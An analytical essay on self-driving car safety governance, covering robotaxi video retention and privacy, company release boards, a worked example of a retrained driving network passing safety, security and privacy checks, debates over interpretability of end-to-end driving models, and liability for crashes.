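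A warrant policy does not protect passengers if the company calls the police. In July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo and reported two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the windows. Police received a report of a "firearm" and approached with weapons drawn, then released the teenagers to their parents. According to the police, Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour. Waymo did not answer NPR's questions, and it is not publicly known whether a person checked the video before the call. If a learned model raised the alarm, a person should check the video before the company calls the police, because mistaking a toy for a gun can put the passengers in danger.

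The security expert Bruce Schneier, speaking to NPR, compared a robotaxi's cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. The comparison is a fair defence of live monitoring, but a driver's glance leaves no recording for others to request. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT questioned whether companies need to monitor people at all, since privacy-preserving technology exists.

Deleting video early can also deprive police of evidence. In January 2026 a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo. By the time police filed a warrant in April, the cabin video was gone and the faces in the exterior video were blurred, according to Jacobs in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*. Police had made no arrest nearly six months after the theft. Waymo does not disclose how long it keeps video, but the dates imply it kept the cabin video for less than four months.

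### Why opacity increases the demand for data

Investigators could explain much of the Tempe crash from a log of what Uber's software had detected and how it had classified each object. A log that lists 100 objects ten times a second, with 20 four-byte numbers for each, takes up only about 5 megabytes a minute. The uncompressed video in the Tesla example takes up about 76 gigabytes a minute, roughly 16,000 times as much, and includes people's faces.

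Engineers need the images themselves to rerun a scene through an end-to-end model. Compression would make the files much smaller, but it might alter details that affected the network's output. Engineers also need recordings of similar scenes in which the car behaved correctly, because a failure is hard to interpret without them. They will want more recordings when they can learn less from the model itself.

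A partly readable design reduces this need but does not remove it. If the car failed to detect the woman, she would be missing from its object list, and only the images would show that she was there.

A system's opacity still does not justify keeping every recording. Recordings that nobody will rerun do not help explain the car's decisions, and the GDPR requires the company to show that it needs the data for a specific purpose. A regulator might also ask whether a design that is easier to interpret would have needed fewer recordings, since the manufacturer, not passers-by, chose the design. The manufacturer's best answer would be evidence that the opaque design drives more safely.

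### What each remedy costs in safety evidence

Access logs record who opened a clip, when and why, with almost no drawback, since engineers can still use every image. If Tesla had kept and checked such logs, it could have investigated the sharing and perhaps told owners like Yeh whether anyone had viewed their recordings. But logs cannot stop an employee who has a good reason to open a clip from photographing the screen. Companies can reduce the harm from such photographs by hiding the recording location from labellers, who rarely need it for tasks such as drawing a box around a pedestrian.

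Synthetic data can replace some recordings of real people in training. A simulator can generate thousands of simulated pedestrians hesitating at kerbs, who have no privacy to protect. But synthetic data cannot show what happened in a real crash, and the company would still need real recordings to check the simulator.

On-board processing keeps the images in the car and sends only results, such as how many stopped school buses the car met and how many it passed. This works well for questions engineers have already thought of. If they later suspect that the colour of a bus mattered, or that the software missed some buses, they cannot go back and check.

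Blurring faces protects privacy but can make the data less useful. It removes a person's gaze, which can indicate whether she has noticed the car. A network trained on blurred pictures might also learn to recognise people partly by the blur, which would be missing on a real street. In an investigation, a blurred recording differs from what the network received, so a rerun may not reproduce the failure. Engineers can measure the effect of blurring by running the same model on blurred and original versions of a sample and comparing the paths it plans. The blurring software will also miss some faces, and if it has the same weaknesses as the driving model, the people whom the car detects least reliably will be left unblurred most often.

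Under short retention with crash triggers, a company quickly deletes data from ordinary driving and keeps the moments around a collision or hard braking. This protects the privacy of most passers-by, but it loses the records of failures that set off no trigger. For example, a car that drives slowly around a stopped school bus may never brake hard. Waymo's first known incident of this kind was in September 2025, and NHTSA asked for video in December. If Waymo had deleted all data without a trigger after 30 days, the video of any unnoticed failure in September would have been gone by then.

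A company can recover part of that loss by also keeping a small random sample of its recordings. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, keeping 1% of the driving for 13 weeks would give it 520,000 miles of recordings at any time. A fault that occurred once every 50,000 miles would appear in them about ten times, even if it set off no trigger, but one that occurred once every 50 million miles would have only about a 1% chance of appearing. For faults that rare, the company depends on its triggers and on public complaints, and it has to stop automatically deleting relevant recordings as soon as a complaint arrives.

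## Who in the company decides, and how do the three sets of controls fit together?

A privacy team may want to delete recordings that a safety team wants to keep, and a security team may want to install a patch before anyone has finished testing it. Before such disagreements arise, a company needs to know who will settle them. The safety management system (SMS) that the UN rules require is the natural place to set this out.

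### Who can refuse a release

A safety management system (SMS) starts with a written safety policy. Under draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a company shows its commitment to safety partly by having an accountable executive approve the policy. This executive should be a named person with the authority to halt the service, since someone without that authority can hardly answer for safety.

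A safety policy needs limits on risk, because a promise to put safety first doesn't by itself help anyone decide whether to release an update. At Waymo, a risk that staff still rate above "very low" after taking measures against it becomes an "escalated issue", which someone must review and resolve by a deadline. Waymo calibrates its risk levels to collision rates, but Favarò and colleagues give no figures.

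Three groups at Waymo handle each release. Each of the company's twelve release criteria has an owner, who proposes targets, runs the evaluation and reports on the new software. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers turns the reports into a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and decides on the release afterwards. Setting targets first matters because a team that has spent months on a release will be tempted to find its results good enough.

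According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the Safety Board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Product executives know what a delay costs, but they also have an interest in avoiding it. Favarò and colleagues do not describe how the Board settles disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safety executives can block a release that the others want. It would be safer to let the head of safety block a release alone, and to require anyone who overruled that decision to sign a written explanation.

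Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, gives its Safety Review Board explicit power to approve or refuse software releases, hardware changes and deployments, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). The board also decides which remaining risks are acceptable. It handles both safety and cybersecurity under a single policy.

Privacy is largely missing from these arrangements. None of Waymo's twelve criteria concerns it, and the listed responsibilities of Motional's board do not include it. Both companies presumably deal with privacy elsewhere, but a release board that never considers it could approve a network trained on footage the company had no right to use. A privacy officer should therefore sit on the board.

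Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, bases its decision mainly on one calculation. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which reprints the company's own text, describes a "safety clearance" before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. Zoox estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, injury and death. It adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operation, including mistakes by remote staff, and the result must meet targets significantly better than human performance. Waymo considers such a complete total unachievable at present. If the total is reliable, Zoox's method makes it harder for a manager to argue for a release that misses the targets.

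However, a fault that matters only in rare situations hardly changes the total. In summer 2026 Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because software in use since 23 April might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes (NHTSA, 2026). Those were all the robotaxis it owned (The Next Web, *Zoox has shown its safety workings*, 2026). Zoox published its framework three weeks after the recall. The faulty software had presumably passed the same kind of check. Zoox acknowledges that its main figure does not cover rare dangers well and runs separate tests for them, but those tests can catch a fault like this one only if someone has thought to test for smoke.

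In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox's Qi Hommes says that 3 million miles of real driving have given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence is plausible for collisions and perhaps injuries. But human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance at the US average rate, so the mileage can hardly test Zoox's prediction about deaths.

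### Checks by staff, suppliers and auditors

Motional's employees can report a concern anonymously or use a "red button" process to call for an immediate safety stop. These channels are especially valuable for an opaque system because a test driver or labeller may notice odd behaviour that no metric covers. They are much less useful if the managers who receive the reports are involved in the problem. Cruise did not mention in its first reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although employees knew. Staff therefore also need a protected way to report concerns to the company's directors and to the regulator.

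Motional also audits its SMS through internal peer reviews and independent assessments, and uses surveys and interviews to find out whether staff feel confident reporting problems. It could make these checks more convincing by publishing how many concerns it received, how quickly it answered them and how many delayed a release.

Control is harder when a carmaker buys its driving system from another company. In October 2026 the UK examined whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the car, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Separate approval would avoid assessing the same system again in different cars. But the UK warned that the requirements might be hard to divide, information might be withheld, and legal responsibility could become unclear. For a learned model, the carmaker's contract should at least provide access to the training record, notice of every retraining and the right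 to refuse a version. Otherwise its release board would have to rely on the supplier's account of what had changed.

Outside auditors can check that such arrangements exist more easily than they can check that they work, and the draft UN guidance is moving towards the easier check. A proposal from July 2026 would replace "effective communication channels" with "the existence of communication channels". Another would stop expecting companies to actively develop staff competence and focus instead on whether they have training plans. A third, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would delete "evidence-based" from the description of safety assurance. These proposals would change the guidance, not the rules, but an auditor who followed them could pass a company whose staff were too afraid to use its reporting channel.

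The EU's assessors examine samples of the evidence itself. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the authority uses spot checks to establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical, and that the manufacturer has put it into practice. The manufacturer holds its confidential analyses, but must let the authority inspect them and must keep them for ten years after it stops producing the vehicle.

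Some changes also need approval from a local regulator. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan in connection with an expanded ODD. A retrained network that drove on the same streets might not require such a request, even if it changed the car's behaviour more than the expansion did.

There is little public evidence of how companies make these decisions in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW developed and released a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, but warns that its examples, particularly their numbers, are not fully realistic. Motional warns that its published assessment may not fully match its current practices. Waymo has disclosed that single events have blocked releases, but not how many or when. Figures on how often a board refused or delayed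 a release would help outsiders judge whether the board had real power, although a low number could also mean that staff had stopped weak releases earlier.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a company runs 2,000 robotaxis. Its current software, version 40, wrongly passes about one in 200 stopped school buses when the sun is low, so the company keeps its cars off bus routes at school travel times. Its red team has also found that a certain printed sign can make a car turn off its route. Engineers retrain the driving network on examples of misleading signs and on 40,000 new street clips, many filmed near schools on winter mornings. The new software, version 41, seems to drive better, but nobody can explain what changed inside the network.

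The table lists the controls the update has to pass. Each owner can stop it, but only the release board can approve it.

| Control and owner | Question | Evidence accepted | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data approval: data manager and privacy officer | May the company use these clips, and are they reliable? | Source and purpose of each batch; hand-checked labels | Unknown source, or faces that the training does not need |
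| Training record: an engineer outside the training team | Can the company trace what went into this version? | Fingerprints of the data, code and starting network | A gap in the record |
| Regression tests: head of testing | What does the car now do differently, and is any of it worse? | Both versions run on the same scenes, plus unused tests | A new failure that could injure someone |
| Threat review: head of security | Is the hole closed, and has another opened? | New attacks by the red team | A practical attack that no other control blocks |
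| Privacy assessment: privacy officer | Could the model reveal someone in the clips? | Serious attempts to extract images | A recognisable person |
| Release decision: release board, with the head of safety able to refuse alone | Is the remaining risk acceptable, and on how many cars? | All reports, compared with targets set beforehand | A missed target with no signed reason for accepting it |
| Monitoring and rollback: duty manager | Do the cars behave as predicted? | Event rates compared with version 40 | A rate above its limit, or one serious event |

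The privacy officer has to approve the clips before training, because removing a clip afterwards requires retraining the network. Many of these clips show children, so the officer first asks whether the network learns as well when the faces are blurred.

The labels need checking too. Waymo uses automatic labelling, and a company that does the same could pass the labelling program's mistakes on to the driving software. If the labelling program also misses flashing lights in low sun, the car will be trained to treat them as off. Staff therefore check a random sample by hand. If they find no errors in 300 clips, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 400 wrong labels among the 40,000 clips.

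The training record lists the exact clips, labels, code, settings and starting network, and who approved them. Engineers can use it to find every version of the network trained on a clip later found to be mislabelled, poisoned or unlawful, though it doesn't explain the network. Ideally, another engineer could also use it to train a very similar network. The two networks would rarely be identical, because large training runs vary slightly, so the company would have to compare their test results.

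For the regression tests, engineers run versions 40 and 41 on the same 200,000 recorded scenes and concentrate on the 4,000 where the planned paths differ noticeably. In 60 of these, version 41 brakes sharply on a fast road for a yellow lorry with flashing hazard lights. The engineers suspect that the network has learned to stop for anything large, yellow and flashing, and they test this by changing the lorry's colour in the images. The head of testing stops the update. The engineers add clips of lorries and retrain the network, and the resulting version 41.1 goes back to data approval.

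If a company trains several networks, chooses the one with the best test score and reports that score, it will overstate how safe the network is. Suppose engineers train 20 equally good networks, each of which would fail an average of ten in 1,000 tests. By luck, the best will typically fail only about five. Motional promotes its best-performing release candidate and then puts it through a separate validation campaign, which avoids the problem if the campaign uses new tests.

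Motional also tests every major release on 15 years' worth of simulated driving. Even at 25 mph around the clock, that would be only about 3.3 million miles. The rarest dangers would probably not arise by chance over that distance, so the choice of scenes matters more than the total distance.

In the threat review, the red team starts with the original sign, which diverted version 40 in 60 of 100 runs on a test track. Version 41.1 ignores it every time, but that is weak evidence that the vulnerability is fixed, because the network may have learned to ignore only that sign. The red team gets two weeks to design others, and the best of them diverts version 41.1 in eight of 100 runs, so the vulnerability is smaller but still exists.

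Waymo's cybersecurity criterion is based on how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do. Staff analyse substantial risks further or refer them to others in the company. In this example, the head of security could accept the remaining risk if the runtime monitor also kept the car from following a detour sign unless the map or a remote assistant confirmed the detour. That rule would sometimes delay the car at a genuine detour.

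The privacy officer then considers what the finished model could reveal. If the company trained the simulator on the same clips, the simulator is the main risk, so testers have to try to make it reproduce a child's face.

The release board approves version 41.1 in stages. First, 40 cars with test drivers follow school bus routes on sunny mornings. If each car meets five stopped buses a day, the fleet reaches 600 encounters in three days. By the clean-record formula, 600 encounters without a failure would rule out the old failure rate of one in 200. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 6,000 encounters without a failure, or about six weeks of suitable school mornings. Until then, the board keeps driverless cars off bus routes at school times.

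At the same time, 100 driverless cars use the new version elsewhere, to check that nothing unrelated has got worse. At 150 miles a day each, they drive 210,000 miles in two weeks. Even with twice Waymo's injury rate, they would probably have no injury crash, so the company has to monitor more common events. If version 40 brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, the company should expect about 210 such events. It could pause the release if there are more than 240, which would happen by chance in only about one trial in 50. Engineers would then review the recordings, since some of the extra braking might be correct.

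The duty manager can pause the release at any hour without asking anyone, but only the board can resume it. For most changes, pausing should be easier than resuming. But a pause can also delay a useful repair, so anyone who pauses a release should have to give a written reason within a day or two.

Rolling back to version 40 is also risky, because it still has the school bus fault and is more vulnerable to the sign. The rollback plan therefore has to restore the old limits on where the cars drive. If the sign's design has since become public, version 40 may be more dangerous than before. The board should decide in advance what would justify going back, such as a serious collision that version 40 avoids when engineers rerun the scene. More needless braking might justify only a pause. If neither version is safe enough, the cars have to stop carrying passengers.

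### When safety, security and privacy conflict

If the heads of safety, security and privacy cannot agree, the accountable executive decides and records the objections. Agreeing on the rules beforehand makes it less likely that the person in the greatest hurry will get their way.

Fully testing version 41.1 might take two months, but someone could print a copy of the misleading sign in minutes. The company should first ask whether it can fix the hole without changing the network. If the hole is in ordinary code, such as the program that receives messages from remote staff, engineers can test and install a patch within days. If the hole is in the network, the company should limit the service while it tests the new version, for instance by avoiding streets where such signs have appeared. It should release the network early only if attackers are already using the hole and no practical limit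 on the service would stop them. The weakness of this rule is that the company may not know about the attacks, because a successful one can look like an ordinary driving mistake.

Detailed logs help investigators understand failures, but they also increase the harm from a leak. Motional uploads all data from every trip to the cloud and keeps it for as long as its retention policies specify. Under a stricter rule, a company would keep object lists, planned paths and test results for years, but images only for a named purpose and until a set date. The company in the example could keep its 60 lorry scenes for as long as it uses them as regression tests, and delete clips that no longer have a purpose.

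The UN rules address part of this problem. According to Sidley, the draft GTR required the car's stored driving data to be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation. That makes a leak less likely but does not reduce how much data a company holds. The EU's ten-year rule covers the manufacturer's analyses, and the manufacturer could probably keep those without keeping every image behind them. But if the images have been deleted and someone doubts version 41.1 three years later, engineers may have the test results but be unable to repeat the tests.

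Openness about faults can also help attackers. A reasonable rule is for the company to publish promptly what the cars did, how often, which version they were running and what limits now apply. It would give the regulator the full details at once, but withhold from the public anything an attacker could copy, such as the design of the sign, until every car has the repair or a fixed period has passed. The fixed period is necessary because a company may never completely remove a weakness from a network, and could otherwise keep it secret indefinitely. However, the details could then become public while some cars are still vulnerable.

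With a learned driver, it can be hard to tell an ordinary fault from a weakness an attacker could exploit. If the company announces that version 40 misses a school bus's red lights in low sun, it warns parents and bus drivers, who need to know, but an attacker could also infer that a bright lamp might have the same effect. The company should usually publish the warning anyway, because low sun is far more common than an attack.

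## Is good behaviour enough, or must the maker also understand the system?

A company can run every pre-release check on a retrained network and still not know what changed inside it. Some people in the industry accept this if the car drives well. Others want a design that engineers can partly understand, or a rule behind every decision.

### Tesla and Wayve: good driving cannot be written down

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* shows a car on a two-way road moving into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to decide how bad it is to drive through a puddle and how bad it is to enter the oncoming lane, and the answer changes with how far ahead the road is clear. In another clip, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross, but reverses and drives around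 some geese that are standing still. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy calling such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit.

This is a good argument against writing all the planning code by hand. But human drivers also speed and roll through stop signs, so someone still needs to understand the network well enough to find out which of these habits it has picked up. Elluswamy doesn't dismiss that need. Engineers can prompt Tesla's network to output objects, traffic lights and a plain-language reason for a decision. But these are side outputs, and Elluswamy says that only the control actions ultimately matter in the car. Tesla's engineers would therefore have to test whether the car's path depends on these side outputs, as researchers did with the written reasons of other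 driving models.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, thinks critics ask for the wrong kind of understanding. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he accepts that end-to-end networks were probably not interpretable five or ten years ago, but says engineers now have good tools for studying them. He calls it "naive" to expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's behaviour to a single line of code. In 2023 Wayve launched Lingo-1, which answers questions about its driving. Kendall told Fortune (2023) that language was a powerful way to make a driving AI understandable.

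Wayve also argues that rules fail when they are most needed. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told the Reuters journalist Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody foresaw, while human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. But Kendall says Wayve can't just add data and hope that hallucinations go away, and wants an architecture that supports a safety case.

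Nissan, a Wayve customer, is not yet comfortable with the system, which it plans to put in a van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system is the most advanced available but "difficult to peer into". Wayve's new London service cannot provide a record like Waymo's to address that concern, because a licensed driver still supervises every ride, as IoT Insider reports.

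### Waymo and the advocates of rules

Waymo also trains its system end to end, so it accepts much of this, but it objects to leaving out the readable intermediate results and the independent check. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. This claim carries some weight because Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone, but neither the interview nor the company's accompanying post includes figures from the comparison. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of testing data. Waymo's rivals have an interest too, since a simple design that learns everything from data is part of their pitch to investors.

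In TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge*, Oxford computer scientist Ian Horrocks proposes a reasoning layer with explicit rules that checks the learned model's behaviour against traffic law and records which rules applied. Horrocks argues that makers will need these records because legal liability moves to them at Level 4. Engineers could also adapt the car to another country by changing the rules instead of retraining the network.

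Horrocks co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned company that sells software for this kind of reasoning. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, the company is working with Ignite by Forvia Hella on a product that would generate evidence for European type approval. Oxford Semantic Technologies would therefore gain if regulators demanded a rule for every decision.

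A more serious weakness of the proposal than its author's interest is that the reasoning layer can justify a manoeuvre without explaining why the network chose it. Suppose the network moves into the oncoming lane and the reasoning layer approves because the law allows a driver to pass an obstruction when the road is clear. The network may have reacted to a shadow beside the puddle, and on another day a similar shadow could make it brake on a motorway. The company's chief executive, Peter Crocker, says the software lets people "see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way", which would be true only if the rules themselves chose the path. Horrocks also mentions reports of a self-driving car entering a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden, London, but a rule against crossing police tape doesn't help if the car hasn't detected the tape.

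### Judging the car by its results

Two doctors, Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol, organised an open letter in May 2026 urging governments to clear the way for self-driving cars. The letter, which 18 other clinicians initially signed, says the safety data have "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore", according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The doctors rely on the 56.7-million-mile study by Waymo's own employees and want federal rules requiring every company to report comparable data. Slotkin says neither organiser is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a self-driving company.

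In an earlier essay in The New York Times, Slotkin compared the cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early, because continuing to give other patients a placebo would be wrong. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier contrasts this with a book in which one of the authors reverses the comparison, saying that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted and investigated.

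Neither side has the comparison with drug trials quite right. Deaths alone don't halt a trial, because doctors compare deaths among patients who received the drug with deaths among those who did not, and Waymo's cars do well in a comparison of that kind. But in a large drug trial, an independent board usually decides whether the results justify stopping, and investigators examine each unexpected death for a link to the drug. The insurers' institute IIHS has partly filled the independent role by finding almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo did, but public investigations of individual failures are much patchier.

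### How far a car is like a human driver

A learner driver can get a licence after an examiner watches her drive for less than an hour. She does not have to explain how her brain recognises a cyclist. It may seem unfair to ask more of a machine that has driven millions of miles.

A short driving test is enough for a person because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Someone who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, so the examiner doesn't have to check. No one can assume this of a neural network, so a maker needs far more tests to support the same conclusion.

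After a crash, investigators can also question a human driver. She may lie, and psychologists have found that people often give confident but mistaken reasons for what they did. Still, investigators can ask whether she saw a pedestrian and compare her answer with witnesses' accounts. A network is easier to investigate in one way, because engineers can rerun the same scene many times, changing one detail each time.

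Human drivers' faults also vary from person to person. Suppose each of 4,000 drivers has a 1% chance of misreading a new road sign. If their mistakes are independent, about 40 of them will misread it, and almost certainly between 20 and 60. If 4,000 cars share a network that has a 1% chance of the same fault, the expected number is still 40, but either all of the cars misread the sign or none do. A city can cope with 40 confused drivers more easily than with a 1% chance of 4,000 confused cars. The shared network is easier to correct afterwards, because one successful update repairs every car, while people have to learn one at a time.

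### How far it is like a medicine

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without being sure how it steadies a patient's mood. According to its US label, nobody knows exactly how modafinil keeps people awake. Doctors rely on trials, and they have good reason to trust them over explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because of a theory about how the disease spread. Trials later showed that many patients survived just as long after smaller operations.

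Every tablet of a medicine contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. If the maker changes the molecule, it has to run new trials. But a driving network may change every few weeks, so older versions drove most of the miles in its safety record.

Flu vaccines are a closer match, because their makers update them every year without repeating the large trials. Regulators accept this because they know which strains changed, the manufacturing process stays the same, and antibody levels roughly indicate whether the new version will work. They can apply old evidence to a new vaccine because they understand what changed. The maker of a driving network knows which training clips were added but has no equivalent account of how they changed the network.

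Doctors can also refuse to follow a medical AI's advice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against every unexplained tool. A robotaxi acts autonomously, so people who defend it by comparison with medical software are relying on the kind of system that is harder to defend.

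### Do test results carry over to new conditions?

Under the outcomes view, a good record in one place is useful elsewhere only if the car behaves similarly there. Kendall describes meeting a road worker who was unrolling something like a carpet beside a pedestrian crossing. No training set will contain every such scene, so the network has to cope with some that it wasn't trained on. Kendall says Wayve was giving journalists rides in Tokyo four months after first driving there. That is good evidence that the system adapts quickly, but a few months of driving reveal little about rare dangers.

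Research results are mixed. In simulation, the five-rule guard cut the gap in clean completions between familiar and altered routes from about 23 percentage points to 11. The readable rules therefore helped most in unfamiliar conditions, the opposite of what one would expect from Wayve's argument that rules are brittle. The comparison had weaknesses, and a research network may generalise worse than a commercial one. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick told Shirouzu that neither type of technology could be called safer than the other.

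Regulators could get better evidence by having each company file its expected rates of collisions, improper stops and traffic violations before it enters a new city. An outside body would then compare those predictions with what happened. If companies that use a single undivided network predicted their cars' behaviour as accurately as Waymo did, over many cities and software versions, the case for requiring a structure people can read would be much weaker, but if their predictions were repeatedly wrong in the same direction, good test results would not be enough.

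### Does readable structure make the car drive worse?

Elluswamy says that passing results from a perception module to a separate planning module loses critical information, such as how uncertain the car is about what it has detected. Kendall says that combining rules with a learned system often gives "the worst of both worlds" or adds cost and complexity. Waymo says its mix of readable results and learned embeddings has advantages over both modular and purely end-to-end designs.

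The two sides are partly discussing different designs. If the planner receives only a readable list of objects, engineers know that everything it used is on the list, but the planner loses whatever the list leaves out. If the planner also receives the embeddings, it loses less information, but it may ignore the list. Providing a readable list therefore loses little information when the planned path doesn't depend on the list, but the list is then least useful for understanding how the planner chose that path.

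Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's cannot settle the matter, because the companies use different sensors, maps and streets. In a fair experiment, researchers would train three networks on the same data, with the same sensors and computing power. One would have no readable intermediate results, one would plan only from readable results, and one would use both. The researchers would then compare how the networks drive in rare situations, and alter the list of detected objects to find out how much each path depended on it. The companies are best placed to run this experiment. Waymo may already have run something like it, and publishing the results would help its case more than another description of its architecture.

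Understanding AI suggests that the practical differences between Waymo and Wayve are probably smaller than the companies admit. Waymo could remove its sensor fusion component if that component stopped being useful, and Wayve may have to add parts that are easier to test as it moves towards a commercial service.

### Do explanations lead to better repairs?

Tesla can repair a fault without explaining it. Elluswamy shows a year-old recording of a car passing perhaps too close to a pedestrian, then shows a newer network moving aside earlier in a replay of the same scene. Engineers can see that this is better without knowing which numbers in the network changed. But they don't know whether the new network gives more room to all pedestrians or mainly to ones who step out from behind a parked car, as this one did.

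Such a repair can miss dangerous patterns, as a medical example shows. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models had learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The network's overall accuracy did not reveal the pattern, but researchers found it in a model they could read and could then correct it.

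Waymo's school bus recall is a reason not to expect too much of explanations. The company found and repaired a specific cause, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterwards.

A regulator could measure the value of explanations by recording whether engineers had confirmed the cause of each serious fault by experiment before repairing it, and whether the fault came back. If 10% of explained faults and 30% of unexplained ones returned, the regulator would need about 60 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so companies would probably have to pool their records. Even then, explained faults may return less often only because faults that are easy to explain are also easy to repair. A better test would be to plant the same faults in several networks, give only some of the repair teams tools for studying the networks' internals, and try the repaired networks on scenes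 that no team had used.

### Is an injured person owed a reason?

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, and the company shows that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. That record may justify having robotaxis on the road, but the pedestrian could fairly reply that it doesn't explain why this car hit her. Her injury is also easier to see than the benefit to others, because most of the people the cars saved will never know it.

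According to a University of York project on explaining self-driving cars, users, developers and regulators must be able to understand what an accountable car has seen, what it has done and why. The people it hits have at least as good a claim to that understanding. An explanation could help an injured pedestrian obtain compensation and reassure her that the company has repaired the fault. It could also show whether she was unlucky or whether the network detects people like her, such as wheelchair users, less reliably. A fleet can reduce total injuries and still shift some of the danger onto a particular group, whose members would then have a strong complaint.

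Supporters of the outcomes view have a serious reply, which is that preventing injuries matters more than explaining them. If a fully explainable car had twice as many injury crashes as Waymo's present cars, it would have had 183 more injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. The people hurt in those crashes could get a complete explanation, but most would presumably rather have avoided the injury. Human drivers don't always explain much either, and a family often learns only that the driver didn't see the victim.

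More data cannot completely settle what people owe each other, but researchers could ask people injured by self-driving cars what they wanted to know and which answers helped. The company can give the pedestrian much of what she needs without decoding the network. It can give her the same basic facts it gives the regulator, and tell her whether the car would have stopped if she had looked different. It can also explain why it judged the car safe enough to release, because people made that decision. If engineers have searched properly and not found the cause, the company owes her that answer too, with evidence of the search.

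### Who answers for harm that nobody can explain?

Understanding a crash does not guarantee that the right party is held responsible. Investigators explained the Tempe crash unusually well, including Uber's part in it, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A robotaxi has no operator inside, but a company could similarly try to blame a remote assistant who gave one wrong answer.

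Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, discuss the worry that opaque decisions make it impossible to say who is accountable. They point to choices that engineers make and could disclose. For example, one camera may detect a pedestrian before another does. The car can wait until its sensors agree, which delays its response, or act at once on a less accurate picture. Someone at the company decides how the car makes this trade-off. Records of the trade-off would help investigators distinguish a crash that resulted from it from one caused by a software bug or a broken sensor. They would also make it cheaper for injured people to prove their claims.

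Courts have long dealt with unexplained harm. In 1863 an English court ruled in favour of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse, although he could not show why it fell. Barrels do not normally fall from buildings unless someone has been careless, so the owner had to show otherwise. A court could draw a similar inference when a robotaxi drives into a pedestrian on a clear day. A faulty design is harder to prove, because in many US states the injured person has to show that a safer alternative was available, which usually requires expensive experts.

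Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person must still show that the car caused the accident, but does not have to find the fault in its software.

If the cause of a crash remains unknown, it is fairest for the manufacturer to pay, because it chose the design and holds most of the evidence. This should not keep safer cars off the market, since a company whose cars injure fewer people will have fewer claims to pay. To test whether this rule works, insurers could publish how long injured people wait for payment and how many claims fail for lack of proof.

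Blame is separate from compensation. The executive who approved the release should have to show what the company knew, which tests it ran and which doubts it accepted. If the company ignored warnings or skipped tests, it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody understood the network. If it tested seriously, limited the service where it had little evidence and reported honestly, it may owe the pedestrian compensation without anyone deserving punishment.
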